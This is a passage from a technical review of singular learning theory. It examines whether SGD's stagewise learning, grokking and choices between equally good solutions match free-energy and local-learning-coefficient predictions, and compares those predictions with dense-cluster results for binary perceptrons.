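Each network also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression network, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries, so the LLC estimates seem to have detected something that standard curvature measures did not.

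The estimated LLC fell in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages. In the regression network, many normalization weights went to zero during those stages, which made the output insensitive to other weights and may explain part of the fall. Performance on typical inputs kept improving. If the loss and $\lambda$ both fall, the leading terms give the later solution the lower free energy at every sample size, so they provide no Bayesian antecedent, though smaller terms could reverse the order. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories don't account for these stages.

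Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran a more specific test in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contains 16 noisy examples of a linear function of eight inputs, and the transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. The training data uses only $M$ different functions. The network can memorize these functions and work out which one fits the examples, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that also works for new functions but is slightly less accurate on the $M$ training functions.

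Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on $M$ functions, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also on unlimited functions. When $M$ was very small, the networks went straight to memorization. For $M$ between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it toward memorization. From $M=362$ upward, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

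The free-energy formula offers an explanation. As $M$ grows, memorization improves accuracy less and should require more complexity, so the crossover moves to larger sample sizes. To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the finished networks. The memorizing networks' LLC rose with $M$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour appeared. This is better evidence than a staircase alone, because the LLC estimates could easily have crossed elsewhere or not at all. However, the estimates come from the endpoints of different runs, which may not resemble the solutions a network passes through during training. The memorizing networks' LLC also stopped rising once $M$ exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect.

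For any finite $M$, the posterior should eventually switch to memorization, but the networks with large $M$ never switched. The accuracy gap is small for large $M$, so the crossover may come after the end of training. Carroll and colleagues also consider limited network capacity, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as explanations, but they don't settle on one.

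### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. In the experiments, the agent is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and at a random location in the rest. A typical agent first moves up or left at random. It then learns to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on the way, and finally learns to go straight to the cheese wherever it is.

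Across 25 runs, the mean LLC estimate rose from 28 in the first phase to 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The experimenters had chosen settings that most often gave two transitions. With some other settings, agents skipped the middle phase. In every run, the estimate declined gradually during the third phase, although the policy barely changed.

Training time stands in for sample size more naturally here than with a fixed dataset, because the agent keeps generating new episodes. But a posterior combines the evidence from all past episodes, while each SGD step in these experiments used only the latest batch. The theorem is also less certain to apply to the first two phases. It covers optimal policies if no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting position, but at a suboptimal local minimum it requires a further condition on the variance. The paper leaves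 the relationship between its posterior and SGD as an open problem.

### Staircases without a posterior

Deep linear networks learn in stages for reasons that don't involve a posterior. Levine presents Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's exact solution for a two-layer linear network whose inputs are scaled to be uncorrelated. The function the network should learn is split into independent components of strengths $s_1 > s_2 > \dots$ (the singular values of the target matrix). If the initial weights are aligned with these components, the network learns each one independently of the others.

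For one component, let $u$ and $v$ be the coefficients in the two layers, so that the network has learned an amount $a = uv$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each coefficient in proportion to the other one and to the remaining error, which gives $\tau\dot u = v(s-a)$ and $\tau\dot v = u(s-a)$, where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $u = v$ at the start, then

$$\tau\dot a = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\bigl(\frac{s}{a(0)}-1\bigr)e^{-2st/\tau}}.$$

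This is the logistic equation. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, then speeds up, and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. With $\tau=1$ and $a(0)=0.001$, components of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 are half learned at times 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, falls from about 2.6 to 0.6, then to 0.1 and finally to zero. Smaller initial weights make the plateaus longer.

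The calculation uses the average loss on unlimited data. With that much data, a posterior would concentrate on the best solution from the start, so a growing sample size can't explain these stages.

Gradient noise doesn't change this account much. Corlouer and colleagues derived a version of the logistic equation that includes it and found that SGD learns the components in the same order but more slowly. The noise along a component peaks while the network is learning it, so the noise carries information about the next drop in the loss, but it doesn't determine which component the network learns next. Their derivation assumes that the weights stay aligned with the components, but the main predictions held qualitatively in experiments without that assumption.

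Stages of this kind also occur in nonlinear networks. In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) studied an infinitely wide network whose output layer learns $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than its first layer, again with no noise and unlimited data. They prove that the network learns the constant part of the target function within a time of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and the linear part within a time of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the second time scale is 100 times the first. They also analyze how the network starts to learn the quadratic part while the parts it has already learned continue to affect the dynamics. Levine describes a result by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that, for targets that depend on only a few inputs, the wait before each stage depends on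 how many inputs the network has to combine at once.

None of these proofs covers transformers, but they show that a loss that falls in steps is not evidence of a Bayesian phase transition unless some other feature of the steps matches the free-energy formula.

### The learning coefficient at a saddle

The rising LLC does not supply that further match, because the LLC is defined only at minima, and the plateaus in a deep linear network are near saddle points, where some directions lead downhill. At a saddle, the volume of nearby parameters with a loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher does not shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, because it includes all the nearby parameters with lower loss.

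Levine poses the choice of a replacement as an open problem. One candidate is a two-sided exponent. It takes the nearby parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, and measures how fast their volume shrinks with $\varepsilon$. This exponent can't keep rising as the network learns, because it is at most 1 at a saddle, however many components the network has learned. Around a saddle, a surface of equal loss separates the higher regions from the lower ones. The surface has only one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so the volume of the layer around it shrinks no faster than $\varepsilon$. For example, when the network $abx$ learns the function $x$, the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle at the origin to $1/2$ at the solution.

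The LLC estimator still returns a number at a saddle, and that number alone can produce an opposing staircase. In the earlier formula for quadratic losses, directions that curve upward add to the estimate and directions that curve downward subtract from it. For the little network, with the threshold curvature set to 4, the estimate is about $-0.33$ at the origin and $0.25$ at the solution $(1,1)$. The estimate rises because the solution has no downhill direction, and it would rise with or without anything like Bayesian selection. Hoogland and colleagues did get stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough tether, but stable estimates don't show what the estimator measures away from a minimum.

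### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that a linear network learns strong components first. With output noise of variance 1, learning a component of strength $s$ from $n$ samples improves the log-likelihood by about $ns^2/2$, so the posterior includes stronger components at smaller sample sizes. However, halving $s$ roughly doubles the training time a component needs, but more than quadruples the sample size at which the posterior includes it, if the complexity penalty is the same.

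Changing the learning rates would separate the accounts further. Suppose two separate branches of a network learn components of strength 1 and 0.5. In the numerical example above, giving the weaker branch four times the learning rate cuts the time it takes to half-learn its component from 6.2 to about 1.6, so it gets there before the stronger branch, which takes 3.5. The loss surface and its learning coefficients are unchanged, so the posterior still favors learning the stronger component first. The reversed order would nevertheless be consistent with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis as stated, because each step still lowers the loss and adds complexity. To be informative, the hypothesis would have to predict which solutions training visits, or when.

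The most direct test is to vary the amount of data. Researchers could train a network on a fixed dataset smaller than the predicted crossover, for many more steps than it normally needs to leave the plateau. If sample size governs the stages, the network should stay at the simpler solution until it gets more data. If the training dynamics govern them, it should move on after about as many steps as it would with a larger dataset, as long as the smaller one still shows the pattern to be learned. The move to $5^+$ with only 1,000 examples is weak evidence for the dynamics, though it depends on constants that nobody has calculated well. A convincing result for the Bayesian theory would be a network that stays on a plateau at one sample size and leaves it at a larger one, with the change near the sample size computed in advance from the losses and learning coefficients.

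## Among solutions with equal loss, does SGD favour the lower learning coefficient?

Networks trained with SGD sometimes move to solutions with a lower estimated learning coefficient $\lambda$ while their training loss stays close to zero. In one experiment, changing the training data shifted networks between two equally good solutions in the direction the theory predicts. But no experiment has yet shown that the lower $\lambda$ causes these shifts.

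### What a clean test needs

At equal loss, the relative posterior weight of two solutions depends mainly on $\lambda$. An experiment to test this has to match the losses closely, because at 1,000 examples a gap of 0.01 in average loss has as much effect as a gap of about 1.4 in $\lambda$. The experimenter also has to know the coefficients exactly or estimate them with errors smaller than the gap between them. The test needs many random seeds because the prediction is about how often SGD reaches each solution.

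A clean test also needs a baseline, the share of random starting points from which gradient descent without noise reaches each solution. If 90 percent of starting points lead to the solution with the lower $\lambda$ without noise, then reaching it in 90 percent of SGD runs is not evidence that SGD favours low $\lambda$.

The one- and two-parameter losses in an earlier section come closest to meeting these conditions. For those losses, the outcome depended on whether the gradient noise vanished at the minima. The moons experiment had enough runs, but its temperature was fitted to the outcome.

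### Two solutions in a grokking network

Most of the evidence from larger networks comes from grokking. A network groks when it fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. Its training loss is near zero before and after the change, which suggests two kinds of solution with nearly equal loss. Cullen and colleagues propose that the memorizing solution has the higher $\lambda$, so the posterior puts more probability on the generalizing one. They don't claim that $\lambda$ determines when SGD switches from one to the other.

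Their networks learn addition modulo a prime $p$. The input encodes each of the two numbers with $p$ entries, and the network has $K$ hidden units and one output for each of the $p$ possible answers. For $p = 53$ there are 2,809 pairs of numbers, and the network trains on 40 percent of them, or about 1,124. The two solutions agree on these pairs but disagree on the rest, so their losses are equal only if we treat the training pairs as the whole population.

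For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues assume the "lazy" regime, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer learns. The hidden units then supply fixed features, the loss is quadratic in the output weights, and

$$\lambda_{\text{lazy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\min(l, K),$$

where $l$ is the largest number of independent features that random first-layer weights can produce on the data. They bound this $\lambda$ between $\frac{1}{2}p(2p-1)$ and $\frac{1}{2}pK$. In the generalizing solution both layers learn, and the count given earlier for networks with squared units yields

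$$\lambda_{\text{feature}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1).$$

With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the bounds for the memorizing solution are 2,782.5 and 27,136. The upper bound is the actual value here, because with squared units $l$ equals the number of training pairs, which is larger than $K$. The value for the generalizing solution is 80,896. The formulas thus give the generalizing solution the higher value, but the argument depends on it having the lower one.

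Cullen and colleagues allow that a trained network may use fewer distinct units than it has, in which case the smaller number replaces $K$. The generalizing solution would then have the lower $\lambda$ if it used fewer than 344 of its 1,024 units. But they found that the final LLC estimate grows in proportion to $K$, which they take as a sign that the extra units in wide networks are not redundant.

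The two formulas also count different things. The lazy formula leaves out the first-layer weights, although SGD can move them. With those weights frozen, 1,024 features generally can't fit 1,124 pairs exactly. The feature-learning formula includes directions that have no effect on the loss. The training loss depends on the weights only through 59,572 numbers, the 53 outputs on each of 1,124 pairs. At a typical exact fit, $2\lambda$ can't exceed that, so $\lambda$ is at most about 29,800. Even training on all 2,809 pairs would raise the limit only to about 74,400. A memorizing solution with both layers free is probably close to the 29,800 limit, and a generalizing one could be well below it if its units share a common structure. Cullen and colleagues may therefore be right about the ranking, but their formulas don't establish it.

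### The coefficient during grokking

Cullen and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training, using only the training data, in 100 networks with different random seeds. The average estimate rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new data climbed sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed a similar path until the networks had generalized, then rose while the LLC estimate kept falling to a plateau. They conclude that curvature is a useful guide during grokking but not a complete measure of degeneracy.

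The sampler's settings may explain why the two curves agreed for so long. Each chain took 700 steps of size 0.0001. For a quadratic loss, that is long enough to reach equilibrium only in directions with a curvature of around 1 or more. Flatter directions contribute to the estimate nearly in proportion to their curvature, so the total behaves much like the sum of eigenvalues. As with the ResNet18 estimates, the fall could therefore come from flattening alone. Cullen and colleagues found that different sampler settings changed the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed and relied only on relative values.

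Higher learning rates shortened the memorizing phase and lowered the peak of the LLC curve. The ResNet18 runs showed a similar link between learning rate and LLC estimate. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate steers SGD away from regions with a large $\lambda$, but they describe this as an interpretation. A higher learning rate also moves the network further in each step, which could by itself shorten the memorizing phase.

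### What memorizing costs

The best evidence that memorizing has the higher $\lambda$ comes from a hackathon project. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the coefficient for a range of primes $p$, averaging over five runs for each. In networks that had learned modular addition, the estimate grew linearly with $p$. They then trained networks on a random commutative operation, which the networks could only memorize because it has no rule to discover, and the estimate grew roughly as $p^2$. For tables up to size 25, it matched the number of memorized entries almost exactly, apart from a constant offset.

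This comparison is between two tasks, not two solutions to one task, so it shows that the estimator can distinguish a rule from a lookup table but doesn't test which one SGD favours. The most reliable measurements for the two tasks also overlapped only at sizes of about 23 to 25.

Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks had only slightly higher estimates of the learning coefficient, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates grew in proportion to width. The networks and sampler settings differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. For the largest prime that Panickssery and Vaintrob studied, the networks contained four to seven separate circuits for addition, but their estimated learning coefficients were all within about 10 percent of each other.

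They also estimated the coefficient at checkpoints during training and reported that it tracked the loss on new data. A commenter could not tell from the curve where generalization began and suggested that the falling training loss might explain why the estimate rose.

### Networks that keep memorizing

Vaintrob has since argued that modular addition counts against treating SGD as a posterior sampler. Networks trained on this task sometimes stay at the memorizing solution even though they could generalize, and Vaintrob sees no way to explain this unless SGD and sampling are very different processes. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution has some posterior probability, so a sampler would occasionally find it too. On this view, the result counts against the sampler account only if SGD finds the memorizing solution much more often than the posterior predicts.

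The leading terms of the free-energy formula suggest that SGD favours the solution with the lower learning coefficient, $\lambda$. If the generalizing solution's $\lambda$ is lower by 10, the posterior odds in its favour at 1,124 examples are about $10^{30}$, up to a constant factor. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, again with 40 percent of the pairs, but only 168 grokked.

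However, the constant factor could be enormous. A difference of 10 in $\lambda$ changes the free energy by only about 70 here, much less than sharpness did in the earlier example with 10,000 curved directions. The formula is also an approximation for large $n$, but $\lambda$ in Cullen and colleagues' network may be more than 20 times the number of training pairs. Nobody has calculated the posterior odds well enough to answer Skalse.

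Grokking supports Vaintrob's objection regardless of the constant. Networks that grok memorize first and generalize later, and in Cullen and colleagues' runs they then stayed at the generalizing solution. The share of networks still memorizing therefore depends on when training stops. A posterior for a fixed training set doesn't depend on training time, so it can't predict this share. That leaves open whether SGD would favor the lower $\lambda$ if it ran for long enough.

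Lakkapragada tried to predict the waiting time from the change in free energy, by analogy with chemical reactions. For the 168 networks that grokked, the fitted line explained little of the variation. The paper's sign conventions conflict, so it is unclear whether a larger drop in free energy went with a longer or a shorter wait. The calculation also omits the barrier between the two solutions, which dominates the waiting time in the escape formula. Lakkapragada leaves the barrier to future work. A second experiment, on 60 toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

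Memorizing solutions do not always have higher LLC estimates than generalizing ones. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada estimated a lower LLC for a wide ReLU network that memorized than for a linear model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so the comparison does not show which solution SGD favours.

### Steering SGD between two rules

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to change which solution SGD finds by changing the learning coefficients. Their transformers learn to recognize properly nested sequences of up to 40 parentheses. The training data leaves out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network can therefore correctly classify any sequence from the training distribution by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by comparing the two counts (the Equal-Count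 rule). This makes the match in loss much cleaner than in grokking. The sequences left out of training show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

Wang and Murfet calculated how the LLC of each solution would respond if a training sequence $x$ had slightly more weight. This response, called the susceptibility, is

$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_x(w) - L(w)\bigr),$$

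where $\ell_x$ is the loss on $x$ and the covariance is over samples from a tempered posterior around the solution $w^*$. More weight on $x$ pulls the samples toward parameters that do well on $x$. If those parameters tend to do worse than average on the data as a whole, the average excess loss rises, and the LLC estimate rises with it. To favor Nested, one adds sequences whose susceptibility is larger at Equal-Count solutions than at Nested ones.

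They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences and found a recognizable type at each extreme. "Almost nested" sequences are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and Wang and Murfet expected them to raise $\lambda$ for Nested. In "almost equal" sequences the two counts differ by two, and closing parentheses are ahead for much of the sequence. They expected these to raise $\lambda$ for Equal-Count. They generated many more of each type, substituted them for some of the other negative examples, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

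| Training data | Measured change in the LLC | Mean accuracy on the left-out sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Rises for Nested, barely changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

High accuracy means that more networks learned Nested. Both times, the networks shifted toward the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. The second intervention was meant to raise the LLC for Equal-Count, so it worked in an unintended way. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation based on infinitesimal changes.

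This is the strongest evidence so far that $\lambda$ and SGD's choices are related, but the second shift is too small to fit a posterior. If mean accuracy roughly equals the share of networks that learned Nested, the odds in favor of Nested rose by a factor of about 2.2. With 200,000 training sequences, a change of only 0.065 in the difference between the two coefficients would shift a posterior's odds that much. The measured LLCs changed visibly, so a posterior sampler should have switched almost entirely to Nested, unless other terms in the free energy cancelled the change.

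The new data could also have influenced training without any preference for low $\lambda$. A rough nesting check that misses the last few symbols accepts almost-nested sequences, but comparing the counts rejects them. Adding many of these sequences makes counting more useful from the first steps of training, so SGD may learn Equal-Count simply because it now reduces the loss faster. The same properties that make a sequence difficult for one rule could raise that rule's $\lambda$, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Changing the data may also change how many starting points lead to each rule, a baseline the experiment lacks. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis and regard their results as further evidence for it.

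### Other reasons for the coefficient to fall

Weight decay is the most obvious alternative explanation for grokking. When two solutions fit the data equally well, it pulls even noiseless gradient descent toward the one with smaller weights. Google's PAIR research group trained over a thousand small models on a simple task on binary sequences, with nine runs at each setting. With too little weight decay, the models stayed overfitted. With more, they memorized first and then generalized, and with more still they generalized straight away. If a lower $\lambda$ were enough to draw SGD to the generalizing solution, weight decay should matter less than it did here, though the models with little weight decay might have generalized after much longer training.

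The shift from lazy to feature learning can produce the delay as well. The gradient with respect to the hidden features is

$$G = (Y - \hat Y)\,V^\top,$$

where $Y - \hat Y$ is the remaining error and $V$ contains the output weights. Once the output layer has fitted most of the training data, the error is small and the first layer changes slowly. Cullen and colleagues describe this gradient as mostly noise early on. Later it develops a component aligned with the task, which pushes the hidden units toward useful features. The two causes can work together, since weight decay keeps the training error from reaching zero and so preserves some of the gradient. On this account, $\lambda$ falls because the network has learned features that use its parameters more economically, and the fall plays no part in causing the transition.

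Changes in the size of the weights can affect the estimate of $\lambda$ even if they don't affect the solution. Rescaling a unit's weights changes the curvature of the loss but not $\lambda$, so an estimate at fixed sampler settings can rise as weights grow during memorization and fall as weight decay shrinks or rebalances them.

None of these experiments rules out every alternative explanation. Cullen and colleagues saw similar curves at several strengths of weight decay and several learning rates, but each setting can also change the size of the weights and the speed of feature learning. Wang and Murfet followed a setup with fixed weight decay, so a change in its strength can't explain the differences they saw between datasets, but faster learning of one rule could.

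A useful control would be to train networks from the same starting weights with the same weight decay, but compute every gradient on all the training data, which removes gradient noise. If the LLC still fell just as far, the fall would not be evidence that SGD samples regions according to their volume. If it fell only with noise, the noise would have contributed to the fall, and the next step would be to compare solutions with equal weight norms as well as equal loss.

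## Do algorithms find typical solutions or rare dense regions?

Nobody can yet compute how the posterior divides between solutions for a network that learns modular addition. The binary perceptron is simple enough that physicists and mathematicians have worked out what a random solution looks like, and the solutions that successful algorithms find look quite different.

### Weights of plus or minus one

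The binary perceptron has $N$ inputs, $N$ weights that can each be $+1$ or $-1$, and one output, the sign of the weighted sum of the inputs. It has to learn $\alpha N$ random input patterns with random labels, where $\alpha$ is the constraint density. A solution is a setting of the weights that gets every label right. With a uniform prior, and a likelihood of one for a perfect fit and zero otherwise, the posterior is uniform over the solutions. Physicists call this the equilibrium distribution, and a "typical" solution is a draw from it.

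Each pattern rules out half of the settings on average, so the expected number of solutions is $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$. A few unusual datasets with very many solutions dominate this average, so most datasets run out of solutions before it falls to one, at one pattern per weight. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions run out at about 0.833 patterns per weight, a limit called the capacity. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this high, and Huang proved that it is no higher, both subject to numerical conditions. In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, Shmalo (2026) verified these conditions with a computer-assisted proof.

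Below the capacity there are exponentially many solutions, but a typical one is isolated, with no other solution within $\delta N$ weight flips of it for some constant $\delta > 0$. This is easiest to see when a "teacher", another perceptron with random weights, supplies the labels, because the teacher is then a draw from the posterior. Take 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns with inputs of $\pm1$. The teacher's weighted sums have a typical size of 100, and flipping one weight changes each sum by 2, which pushes about 0.8 percent of them, or 40, across zero. The chance that a given flip leaves every pattern correctly classified is therefore about $e^{-40}$, so none of the 10,000 possible flips is likely to do so. Flipping $k$ weights misclassifies a number of patterns proportional to $\sqrt{kN}$. While $k$ is a small fraction of $N$, the chance of misclassifying none falls faster than the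 number of ways to choose $k$ weights grows.

Turning this into a proof for random labels requires showing that a typical solution behaves like a teacher. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) shows this for a symmetric variant, in which every weighted sum must lie within a band around zero. The proof works because the number of solutions in that variant stays close to its average, but it assumes a property of a certain function. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) removes the assumption. Neither proof applies to the original perceptron, because its number of solutions is usually far below the average. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the number of patterns be random, a step proposed by the language model GPT-6.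 It proves that at every constraint density, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt{N}}$ of the solutions are isolated.

### Algorithms that succeed anyway

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) compares this landscape to a golf course, where nothing near a hole helps a player find it. Simulated annealing, which samples from a Gibbs distribution while slowly lowering the temperature, does take exponentially long on this problem. But *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristic algorithms that fit between 0.69 and 0.75 patterns per weight in time that grows almost linearly with the size of the problem.

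Starting from a solution that such an algorithm had found, they flipped one weight at a time and kept only the flips that preserved the perfect fit. These walks travelled a distance proportional to $N$, whereas a typical solution would allow no such flip. The number of solutions around the starting point grew exponentially with $N$.

Mathematicians have since proved parts of this picture. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, showed that at low constraint density, a cluster of solutions connected by single flips stretches almost all the way across the space of weights. They also gave a fast algorithm, based on majority votes, that ends up in such a cluster. However, algorithms have so far been proved to work only at low densities. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, cite 0.1 as the highest density with such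 a proof.

Gong, Huang and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could find the isolated solutions. They call an algorithm stable if a tiny random change to the patterns moves its output only a little. After such a change, there is a real chance that the neighbourhood of an isolated solution contains no solution, or several, so a stable algorithm locates an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 84 percent. A stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. Together with the theorem of Gong and Li, this means that every stable and reliable algorithm ends in a set of solutions whose posterior probability goes to zero as $N$ grows. For the symmetric variant, earlier work had proved that stable algorithms can't sample even approximately from the uniform distribution. The stability condition holds for a majority-vote algorithm by Kim and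 Roche and for a wide class of polynomial algorithms, but a version of SGD would need its own proof.

### Counting the neighbours of a solution

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues looked for the solutions that the uniform distribution misses by counting neighbours. Let $\mathcal{N}(w,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from $w$ in exactly $dN$ weights. The local entropy of $w$ is

$$S(w,d) = \frac{1}{N}\log \mathcal{N}(w,d).$$

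They then gave each solution a weight that depends on this count,

$$P_y(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w,d)^y = e^{\,yN S(w,d)}.$$

At $y=0$ this is the uniform distribution. As $y$ increases, solutions with many neighbours count for more.

Suppose there are $2^{0.5N}$ isolated solutions and one cluster of $2^{0.2N}$ solutions, all within the chosen distance of one another. A uniform draw lands in the cluster with a probability of about $2^{-0.3N}$, or about $10^{-90}$ for $N = 1{,}000$. If the count of solutions near $w$ includes $w$ itself, then after reweighting the isolated solutions still have a total weight of $2^{0.5N}$, while the cluster has $2^{0.2N(1+y)}$. The cluster outweighs the isolated solutions once $y$ exceeds 1.5, although the set of solutions hasn't changed.

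Baldassi and colleagues calculated the local entropy of the most crowded solutions with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. They found dense regions at every constraint density below capacity. Near the centre of such a region, solutions are almost as common as they would be if there were no patterns to fit. Above about 0.77 patterns per weight, the simplest form of the calculation breaks down. They took this as a sign that one very large connected structure splits into pieces that are hard to find, which would explain why the best heuristics stop finding solutions at about 0.75. It is still not known whether the limit for efficient algorithms coincides with the loss of the large clusters.

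When a teacher supplies the labels, solutions at the centre of a dense region also make far fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions do, and their calculated error closely matches the measured error of one of the heuristics. Bayesian prediction, which averages over all solutions, does better still. But a single draw from the posterior is almost always a typical solution, so it is a poor guide to how a trained perceptron behaves.

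### Replicated SGD and Entropy-SGD

Counting neighbours directly is expensive. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, avoid it by using several copies of the network. They use a softer count, in which settings $w'$ with training cost $E(w')$ contribute less the further they are from $w$. When $y$ is a whole number, multiplying out the power gives

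$$\Bigl(\sum_{w'} e^{-\beta E(w') - \gamma\, d(w,w')}\Bigr)^{y} = \sum_{w^1,\dots,w^y} \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{a=1}^{y}\bigl[\beta E(w^a) + \gamma\, d(w,w^a)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $d(w,w')$ is now the distance itself. The right-hand side describes $y$ copies of the network, each with its own training cost and each tied to a common centre $w$. Many copies can fit the data while staying close together only where solutions are dense. An algorithm that trains the copies together therefore favors dense regions without having to count anything.

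They first tried this with simulated annealing at 0.3 patterns per weight. With three independent copies, the solving time grew exponentially with the number of weights, $N$. At 6,401 weights, these copies solved none of the problems in a reasonable time, and the fitted curve suggests they would have needed about three billion iterations. With three copies tied together, the time grew roughly as $N^{1.7}$, or about 400,000 iterations at 6,401 weights.

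Replicated SGD applies the same idea to gradient training. Each copy takes SGD steps, with an added pull toward the others that strengthens over time. The noise in SGD is essential because without it the copies could collapse onto a single solution. Since binary weights can't move gradually, the algorithm adds the gradients to hidden continuous weights and rounds these to $\pm1$. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues tested it on a two-layer network with 1,605 weights. Ordinary SGD could fit about 0.3 patterns per weight, and replicated SGD with seven copies reached almost 0.6. A separate estimate of the local entropy indicated that dense regions exist in this network up to nearly 0.6 patterns per weight.

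*Entropy-SGD* (2016) brings local entropy to deep networks with continuous weights, where an integral replaces the count. Up to the choice of temperature, it maximizes

$$F(w) = \log\int e^{-tL_n(w') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2}\,dw',$$

where $t$ sets how strongly the loss counts. The gradient of $F$ is $\gamma(\bar w - w)$, where $\bar w$ is the average of $w'$ under the distribution inside the integral. An inner loop of Langevin dynamics estimates $\bar w$, and an outer loop moves $w$ toward it.

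The distribution inside the integral is the same tethered posterior that Lau and colleagues sample to estimate the LLC, and $-F$ is its free energy. By the volume law, the leading terms of $-F$ for large $t$ are $t$ times the lowest nearby loss, plus $\lambda\log t$. Entropy-SGD is therefore designed to do what ordinary SGD does on its own according to the free-energy hypothesis. Like the LLC estimator, Entropy-SGD also responds to sharpness, because at the minimum of a quadratic loss, each direction of curvature $h$ adds $\frac{1}{2}\log(th+\gamma)$ to $-F$.

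### Continuous weights and larger networks

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found that the results barely change if each weight can take several discrete values. Continuous weights make more of a difference. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) studied a perceptron whose weights can be any vector of a fixed length. Requiring every label to be right makes this problem convex and therefore easy, so they allowed each weighted sum to miss its target by up to a fixed amount. This perceptron also has rare solutions in wide, flat regions and far more typical ones elsewhere. The usual learning algorithms tend to end up in the wide regions when such regions exist.

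However, the typical solutions aren't isolated. At high constraint density the dense regions break up, as they do with binary weights, but every remaining solution still has many others around it at any distance. In numerical experiments, algorithms kept finding solutions up to roughly the estimated capacity, so the break-up seems to stop them only when the weights are discrete. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues expect discrete and continuous weights to behave more alike in deep networks, but they have no calculation to show it.

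*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes similar findings for one- and two-layer networks with continuous weights, where extremely wide minima coexist with many more narrow ones. The wide regions seem to grow around high-margin solutions, which get every training label right with room to spare. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) finds that these regions form when the minima around several such solutions merge.

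Zecchina and Perrupato also review a network with a fixed random first layer and binary weights in the second. With too few weights for the amount of data, no solution exists. With somewhat more, solutions exist, but the dense clusters are disconnected and algorithms probably cannot find them. With more still, the clusters connect and algorithms find solutions. Even then, almost all solutions are isolated and generalize poorly, so adding weights lets algorithms find good solutions but does not make those solutions typical. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, reaches a similar conclusion for the symmetric perceptron by studying solutions connected by paths of low loss. Such solutions exist only below a critical constraint density, where local algorithms can find them efficiently.

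One of the 2015 experiments used real data. It trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights, which fitted all of the MNIST training images and misclassified 1.25 percent of the test images. When the experimenters moved the weights at random through neighbouring solutions, test performance got worse. This is consistent with the finding of Pakman and colleagues that random draws of binary weights generalize less well than gradient training.

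### Is the theory wrong, or only the measure?

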